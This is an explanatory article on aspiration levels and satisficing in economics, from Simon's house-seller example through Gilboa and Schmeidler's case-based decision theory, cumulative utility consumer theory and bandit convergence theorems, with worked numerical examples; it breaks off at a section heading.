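# Aspiration levels and the choice to stay or switch: the Gilboa–Schmeidler models and their applications

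## What aspiration levels and satisficing are

An aspiration level is the lowest payoff that an agent, such as a person, household or firm, finds good enough. The agent satisfices when it accepts an option that reaches this level instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon introduced both ideas to the theory of choice in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. Economists later applied them to repeated choices. From the 1990s on, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built models of an agent that keeps a choice while the results satisfy it and tries another when they do not. Questions about such an agent include when it keeps or changes its choice, where its behaviour settles, and whether it settles on the best option available.

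### The house seller

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a decision-maker knew every available option, knew what would follow from each (or at least the probabilities), and could rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people perform the computations this would require in choices of any complexity, and he looked for a simpler procedure they might use instead.

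Simon's simplest device was to sort outcomes into two classes, giving every satisfactory outcome the value 1 and every other outcome the value 0. Someone selling a house, for example, may regard only offers of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then have the same value, which looks wrong, since any seller would rather have $25,000. Simon's main answer was that buyers may not arrive together, so the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes. When the $16,000 offer arrives, there is no $25,000 offer to compare it with, and the seller needs only a threshold, the acceptance price.

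The coarse scale also saves work, because an agent that knows which outcomes would satisfy it can examine only the options that might lead to them. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions in chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon looked only for clearly won positions, which left fewer than 100 sequences to examine.

The idea of this threshold came from psychology. Ferdinand Hoppe and Tamara Dembo, who worked with Kurt Lewin in Berlin, began experiments on the "level of aspiration" around 1930, and Lewin, Dembo and two colleagues surveyed the subject under that title in 1944. In a typical experiment, a person repeats a task and states what score they will aim for next. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (Ricciuti, 1951) sorts the tasks into groups ranging from motor skills to verbal problems. For Simon,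 the most important feature of aspiration levels was that they change. The Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes them as rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce.

Simon showed in an appendix that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect if the house does not sell that day and the seller chooses well afterwards. Suppose that one offer comes each day for three days, that $12,000, $15,000 and $18,000 are equally likely, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything less. A seller who waits until the second day will therefore get $16,000 on average (a one-in-three chance of $18,000, and otherwise $15,000), so on the first day the seller should refuse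 anything below $16,000, including an offer of $15,000 that would be acceptable a day later.

A seller with an acceptance price only has to compare each offer with it, but finding the best acceptance price requires knowing virtually the whole probability distribution of offers for every future day. Simon thought that a seller without that information would start with a high price, watch the offers, and gradually adjust the price until an offer met it.

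### The search-cost objection

Ever since the appendix appeared, economists have objected that the satisficing it describes is a form of maximizing. If the right acceptance price is calculated from expected value, then a seller who stops at the first acceptable offer is maximizing, provided the cost of looking further is counted. George Stigler based a theory of search on this idea in 1961. In his example, the buyer of a used car keeps looking until one more enquiry would cost as much as it is likely to save. Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued in *Theory of the Firm* that the word "satisficing" wrongly suggests that Simon rejected maximizing. In their reading, Simon's agent maximizes subject to the costs of information and of making decisions.

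The objection is correct for simple enough problems, where the aspiration level is the solution to a maximizing problem. Suppose each enquiry costs $2 and brings an offer that is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the searcher knows this. If the best offer so far is R dollars, one more enquiry improves on it by (100 − R)²/200 dollars on average. This equals the $2 cost when R is 80, so the best policy is to stop at the first offer of $80 or more. If each enquiry costs $8, the aspiration level drops to $60.

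Simon accepted the equivalence but denied that it settled the matter. If we could measure the costs of search, we could rank searchers by how close they came to the best degree of persistence, but Simon wrote that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". Estimating the costs and benefits of further search does not make a choice easier for a person who already finds it too complicated to optimize. An aspiration level lets such a person choose with little calculation and very incomplete information. Simon allowed that aspiration levels which adapt to experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search.

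The economist Roy Radner strengthened the reply with two observations. In *Satisficing*, he noted that people can do better or worse at improving their search methods, and at improving the way they improve them, and that at some level it stops being useful to assume that the agent optimizes. He also pointed out that in some fairly simple and plausible search problems the best policy uses no aspiration level, not even one that changes with past observations. An agent who uses one in those problems is not searching optimally, so satisficing and maximizing predict different behaviour there. A defender of maximizing can still appeal to the costs of making the decision, but unless the defender measures those costs independently, almost any stopping point can be called a maximum.

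### Choosing once and choosing repeatedly

Much of the work on satisficing concerns one-time choices like the house seller's, in which an agent goes through a list of options and stops at the first satisfactory one. Papi (2013), in *Satisficing and Maximizing Consumers in a Monopolistic Screening Model*, gives the example of a car buyer with one aspiration level for price and another for emissions. The buyer takes the first car that meets both, and lower emissions can't make up for a price above the limit. If no car on the list is satisfactory, the buyer may put off the purchase or settle for the best one seen. The aspiration level serves as a stopping rule, and the agent has nothing more to decide once the search ends. Laboratory experiments can test whether people search lists this way.

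A different problem arises when the same decision is repeated, as when a commuter picks a route every morning or a shopper picks a brand every week. The agent usually learns what an act pays only by choosing it, the payoff may differ from one occasion to the next, and the agent can return to an act it has left. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed a mathematical version with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head, and remarked that it contains "no terminal decision". Each toss yields both a payoff and evidence about the coin's bias. In this setting, the agent uses the aspiration level to decide whether to stay with the present act or switch to another, rather than when to stop looking.

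A model of this kind has four parts. The first is the agent's memory, which may hold only the latest result or every problem it has faced. The second is a way to score an act from those memories, usually by its net payoff, which is the payoff received minus the aspiration level H. A positive net payoff means satisfaction and a negative one dissatisfaction. Simon's first draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) already put the zero point of the payoff scale at the aspiration level. The third part is a switching rule, which turns the scores into a decision to stay or leave, and the fourth is an adjustment rule, which governs how H changes with experience, if at all. Models differ in each part separately. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, for instance, the agent remembers whole cases and judges an act by its net payoffs in similar ones, whereas agents in other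 models remember a single number.

### Win-stay lose-shift

The simplest way to fill in the four parts gives the rule that psychologists and game theorists call win-stay lose-shift. The agent remembers its last act and its payoff, and the score is the net payoff on that occasion. The agent repeats the act if the score is positive and switches to the other if it is negative. H stays fixed. Robbins studied this rule on the two coins, where any H between 0 and 1 dollar makes heads a win and tails a loss.

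Let coin A come up heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.4. The agent stays with a coin until the first tail. A tail turns up on A once in five tosses, so a spell on A lasts five tosses on average, while a spell on B lasts 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The spells alternate, and A therefore gets three quarters of all tosses. The agent earns 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 cents a toss. With general probabilities α and β the same reasoning gives Robbins's formula for the long-run share of heads:

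(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β)

An agent who knew the better coin would earn 80 cents a toss, and one who picked a coin at random and kept it would earn 60 on average. Robbins calculated that, across all pairs of coins, win-stay lose-shift earns at most 17.2 cents a toss less than always using the better coin, while the random choice can earn 50 cents less. The rule therefore does well for one that remembers only the last toss. But unless one of the coins always lands heads, the agent will keep switching away from the better coin, however long it plays.

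Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* that an agent who plays such a game optimally, with independent beliefs about the two options, stays after a success. No such result supports the second half of the rule, which is to shift after every failure. If coin A has given 40 heads in 50 tosses, one more tail is hardly a reason to abandon it, but an agent that remembers only the last toss cannot take the 40 heads into account.

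An agent with more memory can avoid the loss. Robbins described one that tracks the average result of each coin and normally tosses the coin with the higher average. It also tosses each coin on certain dates fixed in advance, regardless of the averages, and these dates become an ever smaller share of the total. In the long run, this agent earns as much per toss as if it had known the better coin from the start. It has no aspiration level, and it must keep trying a coin it believes is worse.

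### Why a fixed aspiration level can fail

In the coin game, H was between the two possible payoffs. The same agent can also start with a random act and apply the same switching rule with other values of H, once to the coins and once to a pair of acts, one that always pays 4 and one that always pays 7.

| Aspiration level | Acts that always pay 4 and 7 | Coins with chances of 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
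| Below every payoff | Keeps the first act it tries, whether that pays 4 or 7 | Keeps the first coin it tries, for 80 or 40 cents a toss |
| Between the payoffs | Settles on the act that pays 7 | Never settles, earns 70 cents a toss |
| Above every payoff | Alternates for ever, earns 5.5 on average | Alternates for ever, earns 60 cents a toss |

If the aspiration level is too low, every outcome satisfies the agent. An agent that happens to start with the worse act then stays with it forever and never collects the evidence that would show the mistake. Economists call this lock-in. If the level is too high, nothing satisfies the agent, so it leaves the better act as readily as the worse one. An agent that keeps a randomly chosen coin and one that switches endlessly both earn 60 cents on average. But under lock-in the result depends on which coin the agent started with, while endless switching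 gives every agent the same mediocre result.

For the acts with sure payoffs, any aspiration level above 4 and up to 7 would work, but an agent that could pick such a level on purpose would already know what the acts pay. This is the weak spot in Simon's reply to the search-cost objection, because an aspiration level spares the agent a calculation only if the agent can get a tolerable level without already knowing the payoffs. Simon suggested that the level comes from experience, rising when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falling when it has trouble finding them. He called this a "vague principle" in his 1955 paper.

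Radner formalized the upward adjustment of aspiration levels in a model of a manager who looks after one activity. Performance drifts down while the manager leaves the activity alone and up while the manager works on it. Suppose performance is at 100 when the manager stops work. The manager lets it fall to 90, then works until it is back to at least 100. If the last improvement brings it to 102, the next target is 102, so the target never falls. Radner proved that performance grows without limit if the gains during work outweigh the losses during rest. Otherwise, performance eventually falls to zero, however high the target.

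Lowering the aspiration level stops the endless switching, but lowering it too fast can leave the agent with the worse act. Consider again the acts that pay 4 and 7, with an agent that starts with H at 8 and lowers it by 1 after each disappointment. If it begins with the better act, it gets 7, lowers H to 7 and switches. It then gets 4, lowers H to 6 and switches back. The payoff of 7 now satisfies it, so it stays. If each disappointment instead lowers H by 4, the agent gets 7, lowers H to 4 and switches. The payoff of 4 meets its new level, so it keeps the worse act from then on.

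## A consumer who chooses the same kind of product every day

An agent that follows win-stay lose-shift remembers only its latest result. Someone who eats lunch out every working day also remembers what each restaurant was like on earlier visits, and whether those visits were quick lunches or birthday dinners. Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced a theory for an agent with this kind of memory in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). It describes decisions in unfamiliar situations, where people often cannot list everything that might happen, let alone assign probabilities. The agent recalls the results of its acts in similar situations and chooses the act with the best record.

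### How the consumer scores a restaurant

The consumer's memory is a collection of cases. Each case is a triple (q, a, r), made up of a problem q that the consumer once faced, the act a they chose, and the result r that followed. Facing a new problem p, the consumer gives every available act a score. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, write the score with the aspiration level H in plain view:

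U(a) = Σ s(p, q) [u(r) − H]

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the consumer chose a. The payoff u(r) measures how much the consumer liked the result, so the square brackets contain the net payoff. The similarity s(p, q) is a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the past problem resembles the present one. The consumer chooses the act with the highest score and breaks ties arbitrarily.

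Suppose it is an ordinary Tuesday and H is 4. The consumer remembers a weekday lunch at restaurant A, which gave a utility of 5, and a birthday dinner there, which gave 9. The lunch has a similarity of 1 to today's problem and the dinner only 0.2, so A scores 1 × (5 − 4) + 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 2. A weekday lunch at B gave 3, so B scores 1 × (3 − 4) = −1. The consumer has never been to C, so there are no cases to add up and C scores 0. The consumer therefore chooses A and, if A is closed, tries C before going back to B.

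A restaurant that had yielded exactly H on every visit would also score zero. The consumer therefore treats an untried restaurant as if it had always yielded H, which is why the zero point acts as an aspiration level. As long as a familiar restaurant scores above zero, the consumer never tries a new one, however good it might be. Once every familiar restaurant scores below zero, the consumer picks a new one if any are left.

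The position of the zero point matters in this model. Adding 10 to every payoff could turn a dissatisfied consumer into a satisfied one, unless H also went up by 10. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, the same addition changes no decision.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found the zero score implausible for many new products. A shopper who has enjoyed a producer's other goods will usually think better of its latest product than of one from an unfamiliar producer, yet the formula gives both a zero. They addressed this by defining similarity between pairs of problem and act, so that a good experience with one product also raises the scores of similar products.

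### Sums and averages

U is a sum, so it depends on how often the consumer has chosen an act as well as on how good the results were. Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered an averaged score, V. To get V, the consumer divides each similarity weight by the total weight of the cases in which they chose that act. If the past problems are identical to the present one, V is the act's average payoff minus H.

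Suppose the consumer has had ten lunches at A, each with a payoff of 5. One day A was closed, and the consumer went to B, where the payoff was 7.

| Aspiration level | U of A | U of B | V of A | V of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| H = 8 | −30 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A consumer who goes by V prefers B at both aspiration levels, because H lowers every average by the same amount and so affects only the comparison with restaurants the consumer has never tried. A consumer who goes by U prefers A when H is 4 and B when H is 8, because each visit to A counts in its favour if the meal beats the aspiration level and against it if the meal falls short.

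### What the axioms assume and deliver

Nobody can observe similarity weights directly, so Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out what pattern a person's choices must follow for that person to count as maximizing U. Their 1995 derivation treats each act as a list of payoffs, one for each past problem in which the agent chose it. The agent chose only one act in each problem, so no two lists cover the same problem. The axioms require the agent to rank these lists consistently. An agent that satisfies them behaves as if it had a similarity function and chose the act with the highest U. The axioms are similar in spirit to those Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage used to derive subjective probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's derivation assumes neither probabilities nor a list of possible states of the world. They stressed this difference from expected utility theory in the working-paper version,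 *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1992).

Later versions of the axioms cover how the agent would rank its acts if it had different memories. The most important condition, as Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2020) explain in their survey *Case-Based Decision Theory*, concerns combining two sets of cases. If the consumer would prefer A to B on the evidence of weekday lunches alone, and also on weekend lunches alone, they must prefer A on all the evidence together. U satisfies this condition because an act's score on the combined set is the sum of its scores on the two separate sets.

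V can violate it. Suppose that on weekdays one lunch at A yielded a payoff of 6 and nine at B yielded 5 each, while at weekends nine lunches at A yielded 2 each and one at B yielded 1. A has the higher average both on weekdays and at weekends, but over the whole week A averages 2.4 and B averages 4.6.

The combination condition is not always reasonable. For example, two samples may each be too small to reject a hypothesis but large enough when combined. Gilboa and Schmeidler did not claim that every rational person must follow the condition. Eichberger and Guerdjikova report that an experiment on house prices rejected it when items could be similar in several respects.

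A second condition is that enough repetitions of favourable evidence can outweigh any unfavourable evidence. A diner who once got food poisoning at a restaurant must be willing to forgive the restaurant after enough good lunches there. The theory therefore excludes the voter described in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002), who would never forgive a candidate's conviction for embezzlement, however well the candidate had otherwise performed.

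Under the axioms, an agent must be indifferent among all its acts if every past result was neutral, neither pleasing nor disappointing. The neutral result then has a utility of zero, and Gilboa and Schmeidler identify it with the aspiration level.

Under these conditions, we can work out the similarity weights from a person's choices. The 1997 version assumed that results were already measured in units of utility, and Gilboa and colleagues later derived utility and similarity together. Their method requires the person to say what they would choose if past results had been different. A record of real choices is not enough, because each choice adds a case to memory and nobody can observe the same person choosing with two different memories that cover the same length of life.

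### The same two products at three aspiration levels

Suppose the consumer faces the same problem every day, so every similarity is 1. Product A always pays 5 and product B always pays 3. The consumer has tried neither, and H stays fixed.

With H = 2, the net payoffs are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the consumer is locked in to whichever product they buy first. If they start with B, B's score rises by 1 with every purchase, while A, still untried, stays at zero.

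With H = 4, the net payoffs of A and B are 1 and −1, and the consumer settles on A. A consumer who starts with B tries A after B's score drops to −1, and never goes back.

With H = 6, neither product is good enough. A falls short by 1 and B by 3. The scores develop as follows if the consumer starts with A:

| Day | Choice | Score of A afterwards | Score of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1 | 0 |
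| 2 | B | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | A | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | A | −3 | −3 |

After four days the scores are level again, so the pattern repeats. If the consumer starts a four-day round with B instead, three purchases of A follow. Every round therefore contains three purchases of A and one of B, however the consumer breaks ties.

The average payoff is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5. A win-stay lose-shift agent with the same aspiration level would alternate between the two products and average 4. The consumer does better because they remember each disappointment with B, and it takes several smaller disappointments with the other product to match it.

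### Why frequencies are inversely proportional to shortfalls

The ratio of 3 to 1 is the inverse of the ratio of the shortfalls, 1 to 3. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) proved in *Cumulative Utility Consumer Theory* that this inverse relation holds for any number of products when all of them fall short.

Let dᵢ be the shortfall of product i, which is H minus its payoff, and let Nᵢ be the number of times the consumer has chosen it so far. The score of i is −dᵢNᵢ, so choosing the product with the highest score means choosing the one with the smallest accumulated shortfall, dᵢNᵢ.

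When the consumer chooses product i, its accumulated shortfall, dᵢNᵢ, is no larger than that of any other product j. The choice adds dᵢ to this total, which then does not change until the consumer next chooses i, while the other products' totals can only grow. So dᵢNᵢ never exceeds dⱼNⱼ by more than dᵢ. Swapping the products in this argument shows that dⱼNⱼ never exceeds dᵢNᵢ by more than dⱼ.

After t days, the shares of purchases are Nᵢ/t and Nⱼ/t. The difference between dᵢNᵢ/t and dⱼNⱼ/t is at most the larger of the two shortfalls divided by t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The long-run shares fᵢ and fⱼ must therefore satisfy dᵢfᵢ = dⱼfⱼ, or

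fᵢ / fⱼ = dⱼ / dᵢ

With three products that fall short by 1, 2 and 3, the consumer buys them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2.

The formula also shows that the split between products A and B depends heavily on H. If H is 5.5, A and B fall short by 0.5 and 2.5, and the consumer buys A five times in six. If H is 10, the shortfalls are 5 and 7, and the consumer buys A only seven times in twelve. If H is 100, the consumer chooses the two almost equally often, because a difference of 2 is small relative to shortfalls of 95 and 97. The way aspiration levels adjust therefore matters, since a consumer whose H settled just above 5 would buy A nearly every time.

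An observer can also use this result to infer relative shortfalls from choices. If someone buys two products 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the products' shortfalls must be in the ratio 2 to 3. In ordinary consumer theory, utilities need only rank the options, but here the shortfalls also determine how often the consumer chooses each one. Any mix in which every product has a positive share can result from some set of shortfalls.

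The model allows much less freedom in the order of purchases. Suppose a shopper who has tried neither of two products buys A, then A again, then B. A shopper satisfied with A would never have switched, and one disappointed with A would have bought B on the second day. The model can produce this sequence only if A's net payoff is exactly zero, a case the theorem excludes. Gilboa and Schmeidler admitted that the theory was "too easily refutable" in this form. Gilboa and Amit Pazgal loosened it by making both the payoffs and the starting scores random, which can give every finite sequence of purchases some chance of occurring.

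### When memory changes tastes

After two days, the consumer with H = 6 has tried both products and knows the utility of each. If memory is only a source of information, the consumer has nothing more to learn from B, and buying it again every four days is a repeated mistake.

*Cumulative Utility Consumer Theory* interprets the same arithmetic differently. The consumer faces no uncertainty, and memory affects what they want. Each product's score is a running index of the consumer's satisfaction with it, and every purchase adds the product's net payoff to the score. If the net payoff is positive, the consumer likes the product more with each purchase, which looks like a habit to an observer. If it is negative, each purchase makes the product less attractive for a while, and the consumer appears to be seeking variety.

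In this interpretation, the consumer with H = 6 makes no mistake by returning to B. A meal gives the same pleasure each time, but the consumer does not want the same meal every day. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore did not define an optimum to compare this consumer with. The choices of the consumer with H = 2 are harder to defend, since this consumer may have formed a habit of choosing B only because they happened to try it first.

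The phrase "aspiration level" can be misleading. Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine someone who listens to Mozart's *Don Giovanni* three times as often as to Puccini's *Turandot*. In the model, the operas have net payoffs of −1 and −3, though neither disappoints the listener. They suggest that for pleasures like these, zero is better understood as perfect bliss than as a standard the operas fail to meet. Conversely, someone with frequent headaches who always takes the same brand of painkiller is satisfied in the model's sense without being happy.

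The theory is meant for small, repeated purchases by people affluent enough not to plan each one. People who can pay the rent whatever they order for lunch usually don't compare whole baskets of goods before choosing it, though people on a tight budget may well do so before spending anything.

### Product mixes, substitutes and complements

In ordinary consumer theory, a person chooses a whole bundle at once, such as a month's worth of different meals. The nearest equivalent in the cumulative theory is the long-run mix of purchases. This mix ends up consisting of a single product if at least one product satisfies the consumer, and contains all of them if none does.

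Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the consumer with high aspirations reaches the same mix as a planner with a particular utility function. If the shortfalls are 1 for A and 3 for B, the planner would minimize f_A² + 3f_B², where f_A and f_B are the shares of the two products. This sum equals 1 if the planner buys only A or buys both equally often. It reaches its minimum of 0.75 when A makes up three quarters of the purchases. The consumer reaches these shares without planning, by choosing the product with the higher score each day.

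With H = 2, the corresponding quantity is 3f_A² + f_B², and the consumer moves towards higher values of it. Buying only A gives 3, buying only B gives 1, and mixtures with a small share of A give less than 1. A consumer who starts with B is therefore at a local maximum. Small steps towards A would lower the quantity, so the consumer never reaches the higher maximum at A.

The theory covers substitutes by allowing one product to affect another's score. Suppose the consumer chooses dinner from beef, chicken and fish, and each has a net payoff of −1. If eating one doesn't affect the scores of the others, each makes up a third of the dinners. Now suppose beef and chicken have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to fish. Eating beef makes the consumer just as tired of chicken as of beef, so the next dinner is fish. Fish makes up half the dinners, and beef and chicken share the other half. If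 the similarity between beef and chicken were one half, fish would make up three dinners in seven.

Two products can be complements in this model only if their similarity is negative and the shopper stores what they buy. Suppose that tea and sugar both have negative net payoffs. Buying tea lowers tea's score and, because the similarity is negative, raises sugar's, so the shopper becomes more likely to buy sugar next. The shopper may want sweet tea, which the shop sells only as two separate products, and can get it by buying both in the right proportions over time.

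### Does the sum reward mere repetition?

The main objection to U concerns the diner who had ten lunches at A, each paying 5, and one at B, which paid 7. With H at 4, the diner goes back to A once it reopens, even though nothing in their experience suggests that A is better. A has a higher score only because they went there more often, and if its meals are always the same, they learned nothing from the tenth that they hadn't learned from the first. The average V avoids this problem.

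Gilboa and Schmeidler replied that U describes what a consumer wants to do now, while V describes what the consumer thinks of the product. They imagine a diner whose guest has a single day in town and asks for the best restaurant. The diner recommends the one with the highest V, because the guest has no history with any of them. When asked why they aren't going there themselves, the diner may answer, "Oh, I was there just yesterday."

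This reply works well for a diner who likes variety. It also explains why someone might be fond of their regular restaurant but send guests to a better one. But it depends on memory changing tastes, so the objection still holds for a doctor choosing a treatment for a patient. The doctor should care only about what past cases reveal, and familiarity with a treatment is no reason to prefer it to one with better results.

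But V also has a weakness when payoffs vary. Suppose the best restaurant in town serves a bad meal on the diner's first visit. A diner who goes by V may never return, because the restaurant's average cannot improve without another visit. A diner who goes by U with a high aspiration level will eventually return, because meals at the other restaurants also fall short of that level, and their scores keep dropping until the best restaurant's score is again the highest.

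## A repeated gamble with an aspiration level that adjusts

A diner whose aspiration level stays high will keep returning to bad restaurants as well as good ones. An agent might do better by starting with a high level and lowering it as it learns how good the options are. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out the conditions under which such an agent ends up with the best option.

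Gilboa and Schmeidler designed case-based decision theory for unfamiliar situations, but here the agent faces the same gamble over and over. This suits an agent that maximizes expected utility, because it can estimate the probabilities from a long record of identical gambles. A case-based agent doesn't estimate probabilities, plan ahead or experiment on purpose. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that it can still learn to maximize expected utility over many rounds if its aspiration level adjusts in the right way.

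### The realistic rule

The gamble is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent has a finite number of arms, and pulling an arm is an act. The payoffs of arm i come from a fixed distribution with mean μᵢ and finite variance, and each payoff is independent of all earlier ones. The agent doesn't know the distributions. Robbins's two coins are a bandit problem with two arms.

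Since every round poses the same problem, all similarities equal 1, and the consumer's score U becomes

Uᵢ(t) = Nᵢ(t) [Xᵢ(t) − H(t)]

Here Nᵢ(t) is the number of times the agent pulled arm i before period t, and Xᵢ(t) is the average payoff from those pulls. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score, and an untried arm scores zero. The agent compares every payoff it remembers with the current aspiration level, including payoffs from when the level was different.

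Realistic adjustment moves the aspiration level part of the way towards the best average so far:

H(t) = αH(t − 1) + (1 − α)X(t)

X(t) is the highest of the averages Xᵢ(t), and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration level moves. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret this level as what one can reasonably hope for. They also imagine a parent who can set a child's aspiration level and cares about both the child's success and happiness. Such a parent would also adjust the level, partly to spare the child constant frustration.

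### Two arms that pay 2 and 3

Suppose one arm always pays 2, the other always pays 3, and α is 0.5. An agent starts with H = 0 and happens to pull the worse arm. It gets 2, so H rises to 1, and the arm's score is 2 − 1 = 1. The untried arm scores 0, so the agent pulls the worse arm again. H then rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on but stays below 2, so the worse arm's score stays positive and the agent never tries the better one. Realistic adjustment alone does not prevent lock-in, because the agent can adjust only to payoffs it has seen.

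An agent that starts with H = 10 does better, even if it also begins with the worse arm:

| Period | H | Score of the worse arm | Score of the better arm | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Worse (tie) |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | Better |
| 3 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | Better |
| 4 | 3.75 | −1.75 | −1.5 | Better |
| 5 | 3.375 | −1.375 | −1.125 | Better |

From then on, the gap between H and 3 halves every period. The better arm's score rises towards 0 and the worse arm's towards −1, so the agent never goes back to the worse arm.

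With these sure payoffs, any starting level above 2 would be enough, since the worse arm would then pay less than the aspiration level and the agent would try the other. A higher starting level only makes the agent experiment for longer. If the agent starts with H = 1,000 and pulls the worse arm first, it pulls that arm four times in total, the last time in period 8.

Random payoffs make extra trials valuable. Suppose the better arm now pays 6 or 0 with equal probability, so that it still averages 3. If H again starts at 10 and the first pull of this risky arm yields 0, the best average is the 2 from the steady arm, so H falls towards 2. The steady arm's score then rises towards 0 and the risky arm's towards −2. The agent keeps the steady arm for ever because the first pull of the risky arm paid 0, which happens half the time.

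### A high enough start

Gilboa and Schmeidler call an agent statically ambitious if its starting aspiration level is high. Their first theorem concerns a statically ambitious agent that follows the realistic rule.

*Theorem 1.* For any finite set of arms with finite means and variances, any α between 0 and 1, and any ε > 0, there is a level H₀ such that, from every starting level of at least H₀, the share of pulls that go to arms with the highest mean payoff converges to 1 with probability at least 1 − ε.

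The proof has to ensure that the agent tries every arm often enough before H falls. The first step is to determine how many tries are enough. Let δ be a third of the difference between the highest mean and the next highest. By the law of large numbers, there is a number K such that, once the agent has pulled each arm K times, all the averages are very likely to lie within δ of the true means and stay there. When they do, any arm with the highest average also has the highest true mean.

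The next step is to make the agent divide its early pulls fairly evenly. For n arms, Gilboa and Schmeidler chose a range, from b to B, that very probably contains every payoff in the first 2nK periods. While H is above 2B − b, the largest possible shortfall, H − b, is less than twice the smallest, H − B. The agent always pulls the arm with the smallest accumulated shortfall, so it never pulls one arm more than about twice as often as another. After 2nK periods, it has therefore pulled each arm at least K times.

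H must stay above 2B − b throughout this phase. The realistic rule lowers H in each period by at most a fixed proportion of its distance from b, so H stays above 2B − b if it starts high enough.

After this phase, H moves towards the average of the best arm and therefore towards the highest mean. The shortfall per pull of a best arm shrinks towards zero, while that of an inferior arm stays above δ. The agent returns to an inferior arm only when that arm has the smaller accumulated shortfall. This requires the agent to have pulled the best arm far more often, by a ratio that grows without limit as H settles. The inferior arms' share of pulls therefore goes to zero.

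The proof relies on two chance events, one concerning the range of early payoffs and the other concerning the averages. Each has a probability of at least √(1 − ε), so both occur with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The proof requires a starting level that exceeds b by more than 2(1/α)^(2nK) times the width of the range, B − b. If there are two arms and ten pulls of each are enough, then with α = 0.5 the starting level must exceed b by about 2.2 trillion times that width. With α = 0.99, about three times the width is enough. An agent that lowers its aspiration level slowly can therefore start with a much lower one.

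Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out that no starting level is high enough for every gamble. To choose one that is high enough for a given gamble, the agent would have to know how much the payoffs vary and how close the best arms are to each other. Simon's defence of satisficing had the same weakness, and Theorem 1 only moves the difficulty from choosing the aspiration level to choosing its starting value.

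### Raising the level from time to time

The second theorem removes it. The agent follows the realistic rule in most periods, but in certain ambitious periods it sets H to X(t) + h, where h is a fixed positive number. So however well it has done, it sometimes aims higher. Gilboa and Schmeidler called this dynamic ambition.

*Theorem 2.* Take any arms as in Theorem 1, any α between 0 and 1, any starting level and any h > 0. Suppose there are infinitely many ambitious periods but their share of all periods converges to zero. Then, with probability 1, the share of pulls that go to arms with the highest mean payoff converges to 1.

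Periods 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy this condition. The same rule works for every gamble, and the agent can follow it without knowing the payoffs. Gilboa and Schmeidler concluded that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

The agent in the earlier example started with H = 0 and locked in to the arm that pays 2. After 100 pulls, H is almost exactly 2, and the better arm is still untried. If the next period is an ambitious one with h = 1, H rises to 3. The worse arm's score drops to 100 × (2 − 3) = −100, while the untried arm's score is still 0, so the agent pulls the better arm. It gets 3, which becomes the best average, so H stays at 3. The better arm now scores 0 and the worse one −100, so the agent stays with the better arm.

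A later ambitious period can briefly send the agent back to the worse arm. Suppose the next one comes after 300 pulls of the better arm. H jumps to 4, so the better arm scores −300 and the worse arm scores 100 × (2 − 4) = −200. The agent pulls the worse arm once, H falls to 3.5, and the better arm is ahead again, at −150 against −151.5. Ambitious periods must become rare because they can lower the payoff even of an agent that has already found the best arm.

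The proof begins by showing that the agent pulls every arm infinitely often. Suppose it stopped pulling one arm at some point. It must then pull another arm infinitely often. In each ambitious period, H is at least h above every average, so an arm with N pulls has a score of −hN or less. As N grows, this score falls without limit, while the score of the neglected arm stays above some fixed value. The neglected arm must therefore have the highest score in some later ambitious period, so the agent pulls it, which contradicts the assumption.

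Since every arm is pulled infinitely often, each arm's average converges to its true mean, and the best average converges to the highest mean. After an ambitious period, H returns close to that mean within a fixed number of periods. The ambitious periods and the recoveries that follow them make up a vanishing share of all periods. In all other periods, H is near the highest mean, and the last step of the first proof applies.

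The exact form of the rule matters little. The agent may adjust H in random periods, and both the size and the timing of the increases may depend on its past results. For Theorem 1, it is enough that H moves towards the best average and doesn't fall too fast. For Theorem 2, the increases must continue forever, become rare, and stay above some minimum size without becoming too large.

Robbins's agent also keeps tossing a coin it believes is worse, but it does so on fixed dates, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent goes back to an inferior arm only because its usual arm is no longer good enough. Gilboa and Schmeidler compared their rule with simulated annealing, an optimization method that adds random disturbances to a search so that it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. In their rule, realistic adjustment alone leads the agent to the best of the arms it has tried often, and ambition serves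 as the disturbance.

### Choosing by totals and adjusting by averages

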